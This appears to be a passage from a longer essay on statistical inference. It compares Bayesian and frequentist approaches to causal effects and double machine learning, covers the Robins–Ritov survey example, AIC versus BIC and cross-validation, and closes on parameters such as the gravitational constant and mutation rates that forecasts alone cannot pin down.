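Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, study this problem, which Hahn and others had earlier named regularisation-induced confounding. (Regularisation is another word for shrinkage.) They work with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up many small decision trees and has a prior that favours simple ones. BART forecasts very well. If an analyst has measured every confounder, a treatment's effect on people with characteristics x is the difference between two forecasts:

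effect(x) = average outcome for treated people with x − average outcome for untreated people with x

So it seems enough to fit one good predictor and subtract.

The first test simulated 250 patients with two blood pressure readings. Patients whose first reading was higher than their second tended to have much more heart distress, and doctors gave the drug mostly to them. The drug changed distress by one unit for everyone. A decision tree splits on one reading at a time, so it needs many splits to represent the rule "the first is higher than the second", and the prior penalises many splits. A single split on whether the patient took the drug approximates this rule, because the drug went mostly to those patients. The fitted trees therefore attributed some of those patients' distress to the drug.

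To reduce the bias, Hahn and colleagues use the data to estimate the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. They add the score to the characteristics the trees can split on, so a single split on the score can now do what the split on the drug was doing. Over 200 simulated datasets, the bias fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and the coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 65% to 95%.

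In a harder test, with five characteristics and a true effect of 3, they also tried a frequentist method, the causal random forest. The table shows the results when the outcome depended nonlinearly on the characteristics. The Bayesian causal forest is their full method, which uses the propensity score and a separate prior for the treatment effect.

| Method | Typical error, 250 people | Coverage, 250 people | Typical error, 500 people | Coverage, 500 people |
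|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.26 | 94.5% | 0.20 | 94.5% |
| BART with the propensity score | 0.54 | 78% | 0.24 | 91% |
| BART | 0.84 | 42.5% | 0.31 | 79% |
| Causal random forest | 0.81 | 42.5% | 0.39 | 65% |
| Separate BART models for treated and untreated | 1.48 | 3.5% | 1.11 | 3.5% |

Plain BART and the frequentist forest did about equally badly with 250 people. Fitting a separate model to each group and subtracting the forecasts did worst of these five methods, although it is the most literal way to turn forecasts into an effect. The two models shrink their forecasts differently, and that difference ends up in the estimated effect.

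### Double machine learning

Frequentists found the same fault in their own methods. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who uses machine learning to predict the outcome from the confounders, subtracts the prediction, and regresses the remainder on the treatment. Because the learner shrinks its estimates, some of the confounders' influence stays in the remainder and is included in the estimated treatment effect.

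Their cure requires a second prediction:

1. Predict the outcome from the confounders and keep the leftover, meaning the actual value minus the prediction.
2. Predict the treatment from the confounders and keep the leftover.
3. Regress the leftover outcome on the leftover treatment.

The bias now depends on the product of the two prediction errors. Suppose the doctors' doses vary more than before, so that the noise in the dose has variance 1, and the drug still does nothing. Shrinkage makes both predictions 0.9X when they should be X. The one-prediction method leaves 0.1X in the outcome and estimates an effect of 0.1/2 = 0.05. Double machine learning also leaves 0.1X in the dose, and it estimates an effect of 0.1 × 0.1/1.01, or about 0.01.

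The correction works only if the treatment varies enough for reasons other than health. In the original clinic, where the noise in the dose had variance 0.01, the same 10% errors would give an estimate of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the one-prediction method. After accounting for health, hardly any variation in the dose remains, and half of it comes from the leftover 0.1X.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also fit the predictions on one half of the data and estimate the effect on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. They split the data because a learner fits some of the noise in the outcomes it was trained on, which also biases the estimate. In a simulation with random forests, the double estimates centred on the true effect, while the one-prediction estimates lay far to one side of it, even though the outcome was a smooth function of a few variables.

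DiTraglia and Liu compare plain ridge regression with double machine learning when there are n people and p confounders. The bias of ridge regression is of order p/n, whether a Bayesian or a frequentist runs it, and the bias of double machine learning is of order p²/n². With 10,000 people and 400 confounders, these biases are 0.04 and 0.0016 if the unknown constants are set to 1. If the standard error is 0.01, the 95% intervals contain the true effect 2% of the time for ridge regression and 95% of the time for double machine learning.

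They also propose a Bayesian version, which models the outcome and the treatment jointly, predicting both from the confounders, and draws the covariance matrix of the two residuals from the posterior. The effect is the covariance of the residuals divided by the variance of the treatment residual, which is the slope that the frequentist version computes in its last step.

DiTraglia and Liu simulated 200 people with 100 confounders and a true effect of 2. Ignoring the confounders would have given an estimate of about 1.75. The intervals from the Bayesian double method, and from a related Bayesian method of Linero's, had close to 95% coverage. Plain Bayesian regression had very poor coverage, and so did frequentist double machine learning with ridge regression. DiTraglia and Liu attribute the frequentist method's poor coverage to treating its two predictions as exact, which matters when there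 is one confounder for every two people. Averaging over the uncertainty helped here, as it did with the heart-attack forecasts. But this is one simulated design, and the guarantee for double machine learning applies only to large samples.

### Known probabilities that the likelihood leaves out

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which the analyst knows the treatment probabilities exactly, and a Bayesian still goes wrong by ignoring them. The example is easiest to follow as a telephone survey. People who don't answer correspond to untreated patients, whose outcomes under treatment nobody sees.

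A pollster calls 1,600 people to ask whether they like a television programme. Half are old and answer the phone with probability 0.75, and half are young and answer with probability 0.25. Among the old, 75% like the programme, as do 25% of the young, so the true share who like it is 50%. On average, 600 old people answer and 450 of them say yes, while 200 young people answer and 50 say yes. Among those who answer, the share is 500/800, or 62.5%.

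The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, divides each person's answer by the probability π of getting it:

estimate = (1/n) × sum of (answer / π) over the people who answered

In this example, the estimate is (450/0.75 + 50/0.25)/1,600 = 800/1,600, or 50%. A Bayesian who estimates the two age groups separately also gets 50%. The difficulty begins when there are far more kinds of people than people in the survey. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives the hypothetical example of 1,000 people with 100,000 characteristics each.

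Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that the probabilities are then indispensable. Divide the population into so many tiny groups that no group has more than one person in the survey. In each group, half the members answer with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.25, in an order that the analyst doesn't know. Consider two possibilities:

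- Everyone likes the programme with probability 5/8, so the true share is 62.5%.
- Each person's probability of liking the programme equals their probability of answering, so the true share is 50%.

In both cases, half the people answer and 5/8 of the answers are yes, so an analyst can't tell from such data alone, however much there is, whether the true share of yes is 62.5% or 50%. An analyst who also knows each person's probability of answering can tell, because the Horvitz–Thompson estimate settles near the true share.

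Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence in the data about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible value of that quantity. The known probabilities of answering multiply the likelihood by the same constant whatever people think of the programme, so they cancel when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior. A Bayesian therefore reaches the same conclusion whatever those probabilities are, unless the prior depends on them.

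Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores the probabilities of treatment can be uniformly consistent. At every sample size, some possible population gives it a large error. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that maximum likelihood, a frequentist method, also obeys the likelihood principle and fails in the same way.

If every person's probability of answering is at least δ, a guaranteed 95% interval for n people extends √(ln 40 / (2nδ²)) on either side of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. With δ = 0.25, that is 17 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.7 points for 100,000. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, but Wasserman notes in the essay on Frasian inference that a Bayesian region with correct coverage can't shrink faster than a logarithmic rate. Going from 1,000 people to a million makes the Horvitz–Thompson interval about 32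 times narrower, while a region that shrinks at a rate of 1/ln n would become only twice as narrow.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator also has faults. *Comment* (2008), part of a debate about such weights, describes a simulated study of 1,000 people in which a misspecified model gave one treated person a probability of treatment below 1/17,000. If someone in a real study had a probability that low, that person alone could push the estimate of a proportion above 17. Robins and Wasserman recommend improved versions that avoid this, one of which fits a regression for the outcome and adds 1/π as a predictor.

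### Do the Bayesian replies succeed?

The economist Christopher Sims suggested discarding the original data and modelling the values (answer / π) directly. The posterior then behaves like the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works but find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. They call this kind of approach "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would use it when the frequentist estimate is available.

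A Bayesian could also assume that similar people give similar answers, and use each answer to help estimate those of people who were never reached. This helps a good deal when people are compared on one or two characteristics, but with 100,000, almost nobody closely resembles anybody else, and the assumption has to be so strong that it introduces a large bias.

The most natural reply is to use a prior that depends on the treatment probabilities, π. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues built one in which each person's expected answer is a function of 1/π, and its estimate of the overall share agrees with Horvitz–Thompson up to an error that shrinks like 1/√n. But even with unlimited data, the same posterior gives wrong estimates of other quantities, such as the share among people who are likely to answer. In *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025), Ritov objects that an analyst who needs a different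 prior for each question about one dataset is not using the prior to express beliefs.

The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) tries to do without a special prior. It computes an ordinary posterior, uses it with the known probabilities to predict new surveys, and arrives at a formula close to Horvitz–Thompson. One weak step in the derivation replaces the number of people called in each group with the number who answered divided by π. This is accurate for large groups, but in this example nearly every group has one person or none. The final formula is also close to Horvitz–Thompson only if the prior is very wide. With a prior variance equal to the noise variance, a group with a single answer gets half the weight it should.

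Linero's argument is a better defence, because it gives Bayesians a reason of their own to use the treatment probabilities. A prior that ignores them amounts to near-certainty that there is no selection bias, which few people who worry about confounding believe. Robins and Ritov had argued that once a Bayesian has learned everything the person who set the probabilities believes about the outcomes, the probabilities themselves add no information. That may be true of a trial whose designer wrote everything down, but it is rarely true of a clinic, where the doctor's choice of treatment often reflects something that never reached the records. Even unrelated quantities can be correlated by chance, since two smooth curves drawn independently often correlate strongly over a limited range.

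In the survey with tiny groups, a Bayesian who treats the probability of answering as another characteristic has only two averages to learn, 75% for people who usually answer and 25% for those who usually don't. These give the correct overall share of 50%. Ordinary forecast scores would also favour this model, because its Brier score on new people who answer is 0.188, compared with 0.234 for forecasting 62.5% every time.

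So the Bayesian replies work as methods, but they don't rescue the likelihood principle, because the Bayesian has to use the prior to bring in the information that the principle leaves out of the likelihood. They also don't match the Horvitz–Thompson guarantee, which holds no matter how the outcomes depend on people's characteristics. In practice, Bayesians and frequentists have ended up with similar methods, with both adding the treatment probability to a model of the outcome. The review *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) finds that Bayesians still don't agree on how to add it, and *Posterior Predictive Propensity Scores and p-Values* (2022) calls one common way useful but "somewhat unnatural".

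### An effect as a forecast

Someone who judges methods only by their predictions can reply that a treatment effect is itself a prediction. The claim that the drug adds 0.99 per unit is a forecast of what will happen if someone raises a patient's dose. In the dose example, that forecast failed when researchers set the doses themselves. On this view, the earlier test used the wrong held-out outcomes, and the black-box argument still holds if the outcomes come from interventions.

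Nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. Randomisation gets around this. Suppose a patient's outcome would be 5 with the drug and 3 without it, and a fair coin decides whether they get it. We score the patient as 5/0.5 = 10 if treated and as −3/0.5 = −6 if not. The average of 10 and −6 is 2, the true effect. *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) proves that this works for any known probability of treatment. The method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again, applied once to the treated and once to the untreated.

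A critic can therefore grade predicted effects by their squared distance from these reweighted outcomes. For patients like this one, the correct forecast of 2 does better in the long run, with an average score of 64 compared with 68 for a forecast of 0. The scores are so noisy, though, that it takes about 256 such patients for the difference to reach two standard errors.

A good predictor of outcomes reduces the noise. If the critic first subtracts a forecast of 4 from the patient's outcome, the reweighted value is (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2 with the drug and −(3 − 4)/0.5 = 2 without it, so it is the same however the coin lands. With real patients some noise would remain. Subtracting even a poor forecast introduces no bias, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the coin or on that patient's outcome.

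I think the predictivist's answer is right where such experiments exist, and it favours neither tradition, because a Bayesian and a frequentist can submit predicted effects to the same test. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) makes the related point that a trial supplies the treatment probabilities that Robins and Ritov's theorem requires. A trial large enough to score predicted effects usually estimates the average effect well by itself, so comparing predictions is more useful for finer questions, such as which patients benefit most.

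Often there is no trial. Hahn and colleagues apply their method to the effect of smoking on medical spending, and nobody can assign people to smoke. Both their method and double machine learning assume that the data include every confounder. If smokers differ from non-smokers in some unrecorded way, both methods can forecast the spending of new smokers and non-smokers very well and still be wrong about the effect of smoking on it. Testing the forecasts on held-out people from the same population can't reveal this error, for the same reason that testing on the clinic's patients couldn't reveal that the drug was useless.

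Researchers can still test the methods where they know the true effect. DiTraglia and Liu cite a study by Gordon and others that built observational data from randomised trials. By their account, Gordon and others ended up questioning the assumption that adjusting for the recorded characteristics is enough. Since 2016, the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference has run a competition in which entrants estimate effects in artificial datasets and the organisers score the errors and the coverage of the intervals.

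As in the challenge of 25 numbers, the winner on artificial data depends on who wrote the test. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, a linear regression with shrinkage had the smallest typical error of all the methods when the outcomes followed a linear formula. Its error was 0.14 with 250 people, and its intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. When the outcomes followed a nonlinear formula, its error was 1.77 and its intervals contained the true effect 1.5% of the time.

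## Finding the true model

An analyst who doesn't know whether outcomes follow a linear or a nonlinear formula might want to find out which, and scientists often want to know this for its own sake. Finding the true formula can conflict with finding the best predictor, as the standard criteria for choosing among models show.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) aims at prediction, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) aims at the true model. For each candidate model, the analyst calculates

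AIC = −2 log L + 2d

BIC = −2 log L + d log n

and picks the model with the lowest value. L is the probability that the model gives the data when its parameters take their best-fitting values, d is the number of parameters, and n is the number of observations. Both criteria reward a good fit and charge for each parameter, and they differ only in the charge.

Suppose a coin lands heads 532 times in 1,000 tosses. In one model the coin is fair, so there are no parameters to estimate. In the other, the chance of heads can take any value, so d is 1, and the best fit is 0.532. The second model lowers −2 log L by 4.1. The penalty for its extra parameter is 2 under AIC, which therefore selects it, but log 1,000, or 6.9, under BIC, which selects the fair coin.

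### Where the two charges come from

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, explain that Akaike wanted to estimate how well a fitted model would score on new data. On average, estimating a useless parameter lowers −2 log L by about 1 on the data used to fit the model, because the estimate fits some of the noise, and raises it by about 1 on an equal amount of new data. AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter corrects for this gap. In effect, AIC estimates whether a parameter's true effect is larger than the standard error of its estimate, which is when including it improves forecasts.

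BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison that scores each model by the probability it assigned to the data in advance, averaged over its prior. Under the fair-coin model, exactly 532 heads has a probability of 0.0033. Under the other model, with a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 has the same probability, 0.0010. The data therefore favour the fair coin by 3.3 to 1, although the other model fits them better. BIC's approximation gives 4.1 to 1.

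The shortcut leaves out a factor that depends on the prior and does not disappear with more data. If the prior is a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same tosses favour the biased coin by 2.2 to 1. The two priors lead to similar forecasts for a biased coin, 0.532 and 0.520, but to opposite conclusions about whether the coin is fair. So a prior can matter more for choosing the true model than for prediction.

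### Yang's theorem

If the coin really is fair, the drop in −2 log L behaves like the square of a draw from a standard bell curve. AIC adds a useless parameter when the drop exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time. With 1,000 observations, BIC adds one when the drop exceeds 6.9, which happens about 0.9% of the time. With ten unrelated useless parameters and the same 1,000 observations, AIC adds at least one 82% of the time and BIC 8%. After a million observations, the rate for a single parameter is still 16% for AIC but 0.02% for BIC.

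Statisticians call a criterion consistent if its chance of picking the true model approaches 1 as data accumulate. BIC is consistent when the true model is among the candidates, and AIC is not. But AIC's worst-case forecast error, meaning the error at whichever parameter value makes its forecasts worst for a given amount of data, shrinks as fast as any method can achieve.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved for regression that no criterion can have both properties. The table shows why, for the choice of whether to include one parameter, given 1,000 observations. It gives the expected squared error each policy adds to a forecast, as a multiple of the error from estimating the parameter.

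| True effect, in standard errors | Always leave it out | Always include it | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.41 |
| 2.6 | 6.76 | 1 | 1.44 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

BIC does worst when the effect is real but close to its threshold of about 2.6 standard errors. A coin with about a 54% chance of heads is at that threshold, and BIC would select the fair-coin model for it about half the time. A criterion's threshold must keep rising as the data grow if it is to stop admitting useless parameters. A real effect can always lie just below the threshold, and the error from leaving it out is the square of its size, so the worst case grows with the threshold. BIC's worst case rises from 4.0 with 1,000 observations to 7.7 with a million, while AIC's stays at 1.65.

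The theorem in Yang (2008), *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, also shows that consistency conflicts with keeping the worst-case error low. If a criterion admits a useless parameter with probability q, its worst-case error is at least of order (−log q)/n, a bound that rises as q falls. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the same conflict arises when choosing the number of components in a mixture, such as whether batting ability comes from one group of players or two.

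Despite the theorem, BIC can still forecast any particular coin well. With a million tosses, its worst case is a coin with about a 50.2% chance of heads, and it will have selected the biased-coin model for the 54% coin long before then. The extra error is also small for a single parameter. With 1,000 observations, BIC's worst case adds 0.4% to the squared error that noise alone would cause, compared with 0.1% for always including the parameter. But the table contradicts the common advice to use BIC whenever the true model is simple enough to be on the list. Yang calls that advice far from accurate. In most rows the larger model is true and on the list, and AIC still forecasts better.

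Averaging the models does not avoid the conflict. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) notes that Bayesian model averaging with subjective priors also misses the best worst-case rate. With equal prior weights and a uniform prior on the biased coin, a Bayesian who saw 532 heads would give the fair coin a weight of 77% and forecast 0.508. If the true chance of heads is 0.54, this forecast is further off than the biased-coin model's 0.532. A Bayesian who believes the prior could fairly reply that the worst case is the wrong standard.

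Some methods nearly have both properties. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes a method for averaging over forecasters that start with a simple model and later switch to a larger one. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), choosing models this way is consistent and loses only a factor of order log log n in prediction. Ignoring constants, log log n is 2.6 for a million observations, while log n is 13.8.

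### Cross-validation and the model that is too large

Leave-one-out cross-validation scores forecasts directly instead of using these formulas, but Ding and colleagues report that it behaves like AIC when there are many observations. It therefore also includes a useless parameter about 16% of the time, however large the sample.

*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* demonstrates this with a simulated 100-sided die, rolled up to 10,000 times. One model assumed all sides were equally probable, and the other learned each side's frequency from the data. When the die was fair, the Bayesian comparison favoured the simple model more and more strongly. The cross-validation score stayed roughly flat, because the learning model's forecasts became almost the same as the simple model's.

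Larger test sets help only if they grow faster than the training sets. Yang simulated a choice between two versions of a classifier, one using two informative variables and the other adding a third that was noise. The table shows how often cross-validation picked the smaller, correct version. With 100 cases, the classifiers were trained on 30 and tested on 70.

| Total cases | Extra cases split evenly | 70% always for testing | Testing share rising from 70% to 90% |
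|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 300 | 82.5% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| 500 | 80.3% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| 700 | 76.8% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| 900 | 77.2% | 88.0% | 97.6% |

When half of the extra cases went to training, more data made the choice worse. Both versions improved with training until their forecasts were nearly the same, and the test set grew too slowly to distinguish them. In 1993 Jun Shao proved for linear regression that, for the choice to be reliable, the test set must become far larger than the training set as the data grow. Using most of the data for testing makes sense when the goal is to find the true model, but usually not when the goal is only to forecast well.

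One-step-ahead scoring, which the prequential principle allows, is better than leave-one-out at finding the true model because it includes the early forecasts. Suppose a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of its tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the forecaster who always says 0.5 leads the user of Laplace's formula by 3.2 in total log score, and after a million by 6.7. The last 500,000 tosses contribute only about 0.35 of that 6.7. A test on those tosses alone would hardly distinguish the forecasters, but the full record gives a likelihood ratio of about 800 to 1 for the fair coin. Laplace's formula gives the Bayesian forecasts under a uniform prior, so the lead in total score is the log of the Bayes factor. Ding and colleagues report that summing one-step-ahead squared errors behaves like BIC, but like AIC if the scoring starts late enough. So forecasts and outcomes alone can identify the true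 model, if it is among the candidates and the record goes back to the start.

The true model may not be among the candidates. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, point out that trying to identify it then makes no sense, though trying to estimate well still does. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models for which BIC, a consistent criterion, ends up choosing the model with fewer parameters even though the other predicts better.

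The statistician Aki Vehtari defends cross-validation in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. Vehtari thinks the true model is rarely among the candidates, and argues that if two models forecast almost equally well, it doesn't matter for prediction which one an analyst uses. When one model extends another, Vehtari would keep the larger one, because fixing a parameter in advance understates the uncertainty.

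A true model on the list is not always the best predictor. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.52, the forecast 0.5 is always off by 0.02. The estimate k/n, from k heads in n tosses, comes from a model that contains the truth, but its typical error is larger than 0.02 until about 625 tosses, so the false model forecasts better up to then.

### Ten models of house prices

With many related variables, it is even harder to tell from good forecasts which variables matter. In *Machine Learning* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2017), Mullainathan and Spiess predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 characteristics, such as the number of rooms and the floor area. They used 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, training on 10,000 and testing on the rest. The lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, explained 43.3% of the variation in the held-out values,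 compared with 41.7% for ordinary regression and 45.5% for a random forest.

The fitted lasso ignored the number of dining rooms. To test whether such an omission was meaningful, Mullainathan and Spiess divided all the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each. They kept the penalty the same so that any differences came from the data. The ten models predicted about equally well, and each left out more than half of the variables, but few variables were consistently kept or left out.

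This happens because correlated variables can stand in for one another. Suppose floor area and the number of rooms have a correlation of 0.95 and each adds 0.5 to the log price per standard deviation, with noise of variance 1. A model with both variables explains 49.4% of the variation. A model with either one alone explains 48.1% and gives that variable a weight of 0.975. A reader who took the weights literally would conclude that one characteristic matters almost twice as much as it does and the other not at all.

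More data do not always solve the problem. The lasso reliably finds the right variables only if the irrelevant ones are at most weakly related to the relevant ones, which Mullainathan and Spiess think is unrealistic for housing data. They warn against treating the weight that a wage-predicting algorithm gives race as a measure of discrimination. If the algorithm can use neighbourhood or school in place of race, it may give race no weight and still forecast lower wages for the same people.

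A Bayesian who used a Laplace prior and reported the peak of the posterior would get the same unstable list of variables. A Bayesian who reported the whole posterior over possible lists would show that many were about equally probable, and a frequentist can learn much the same by refitting the model to resampled data. With either check, a researcher can tell whether the data support one model or many that predict about equally well. A single score on held-out homes can't show this.

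### Explaining and predicting as separate goals

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explaining and predicting require different choices throughout an analysis. A researcher who wants to explain starts from a causal theory and tries to make the model match it with as little bias as possible. A forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias in exchange for less noise, as with the 0.52 coin. Shmueli counts any method that produces predictions as a predictive model, whether Bayesian or frequentist.

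On this view, a good fit to a theory does not show that the model forecasts well, nor do good forecasts confirm the theory. Researchers often don't test their models' forecasts. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers published from 1990 to 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Of the 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, seven had done proper predictive modelling or testing.

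Shmueli still thinks prediction helps science. Scientists can use forecasts to decide between competing theories, and a flexible predictor can show how much is left to explain. In the house-price study, the random forest explained more of the held-out variation than ordinary regression, but by less than four percentage points. An economist with a linear theory of house prices therefore has little to gain by making the theory more complicated without adding new kinds of data.

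### Parameters as tools

Predictivists such as de Finetti deny that there are two equally important goals. *The diachronic Bayesian* quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to concentrate "not on Greek letters but on the Roman letters". Greek letters stand for parameters, and Roman letters for things people can observe.

Laplace's rule of succession shows that a parameter can be optional. An urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each random draw, the ball goes back in along with another of the same mark. After k heads in n draws, the chance that the next ball is marked heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's formula, yet the urn contains no fixed, unknown θ. De Finetti proved that anyone who considers the order of an endless series of tosses irrelevant can describe their forecasts as an average over possible values of θ, but they can also state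 those forecasts without θ.

Predictivists also argue that anyone can check a forecast later, while parameters usually can't be observed. For this reason, Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, prefer to define the problem in terms of future observations. Clarke and Yao go further and hold that an estimate is only as good as the predictions it supports. They would rather have a predictor that has passed its tests than a convincing but untested model. They admit that the best predictor is often an average of incompatible models and has no clear physical meaning.

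If the predictivists are right, Yang's theorem matters little. A criterion can admit a useless parameter 16% of the time, and ten house-price models can use different variables, without doing any harm as long as the forecasts are good. Their view is harder to defend when scientists want to know the value of a parameter, such as a physical constant or a mutation rate, for its own sake.

### When the parameter is the object

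The gravitational constant G sets the strength of gravity. Satellite orbits depend on G multiplied by the mass of the Earth, so if G were half as large and the Earth had twice the mass, every satellite would move exactly as it does now. A model fitted to orbits can therefore forecast new orbits almost perfectly with the wrong value of G, and no number of held-out orbits would reveal the error. Physicists find G by measuring the tiny attraction between objects of known mass in a laboratory.

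Mutation rates pose the same problem. Suppose the DNA of two species differs at 1.2% of sites. A rate of one mutation per billion sites per year implies that their common ancestor lived 6 million years ago, and half that rate implies 12 million. Under both explanations, 1.2% of the next sites compared should differ, so their forecasts will always score the same. But with 6 billion sites and 30 years between generations, a child should carry about 180 new mutations under the faster rate and 90 under the slower one. Chance would change these numbers by only 10 to 15, so sequencing one child and its parents would be enough to tell which rate is right.

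As with treatment effects, a predictivist can reasonably say that both examples support their view, since each dispute comes down to comparing a forecast with an observation. The same reply works for the die simulation, because two models that make the same forecasts about future rolls may make different forecasts about caliper measurements of the die. On this view, a parameter is a compact summary of forecasts about many kinds of observation, and judging it by those forecasts loses little.

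But this defence gives up part of the black-box argument. Held-out outcomes from the same source would never have distinguished between the two mutation rates. To do that, someone had to understand the model well enough to see that the rate also applies within families, and assume that it was the same there as over millions of years. An opaque predictor of differences between species, however accurate, has no parameter to carry over to the new experiment.

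A second kind of observation may also be unavailable. If nobody could sequence families or date fossils, the sequence comparisons would determine only the product of the mutation rate and the time since the common ancestor. A frequentist would report that the data can't determine the date. A Bayesian would report a distribution for it, but the prior would determine how the product was divided between rate and time, however many sites they compared. The two would issue the same forecasts and get the same scores, so a biologist who wanted the date would have to decide whether to believe the prior.
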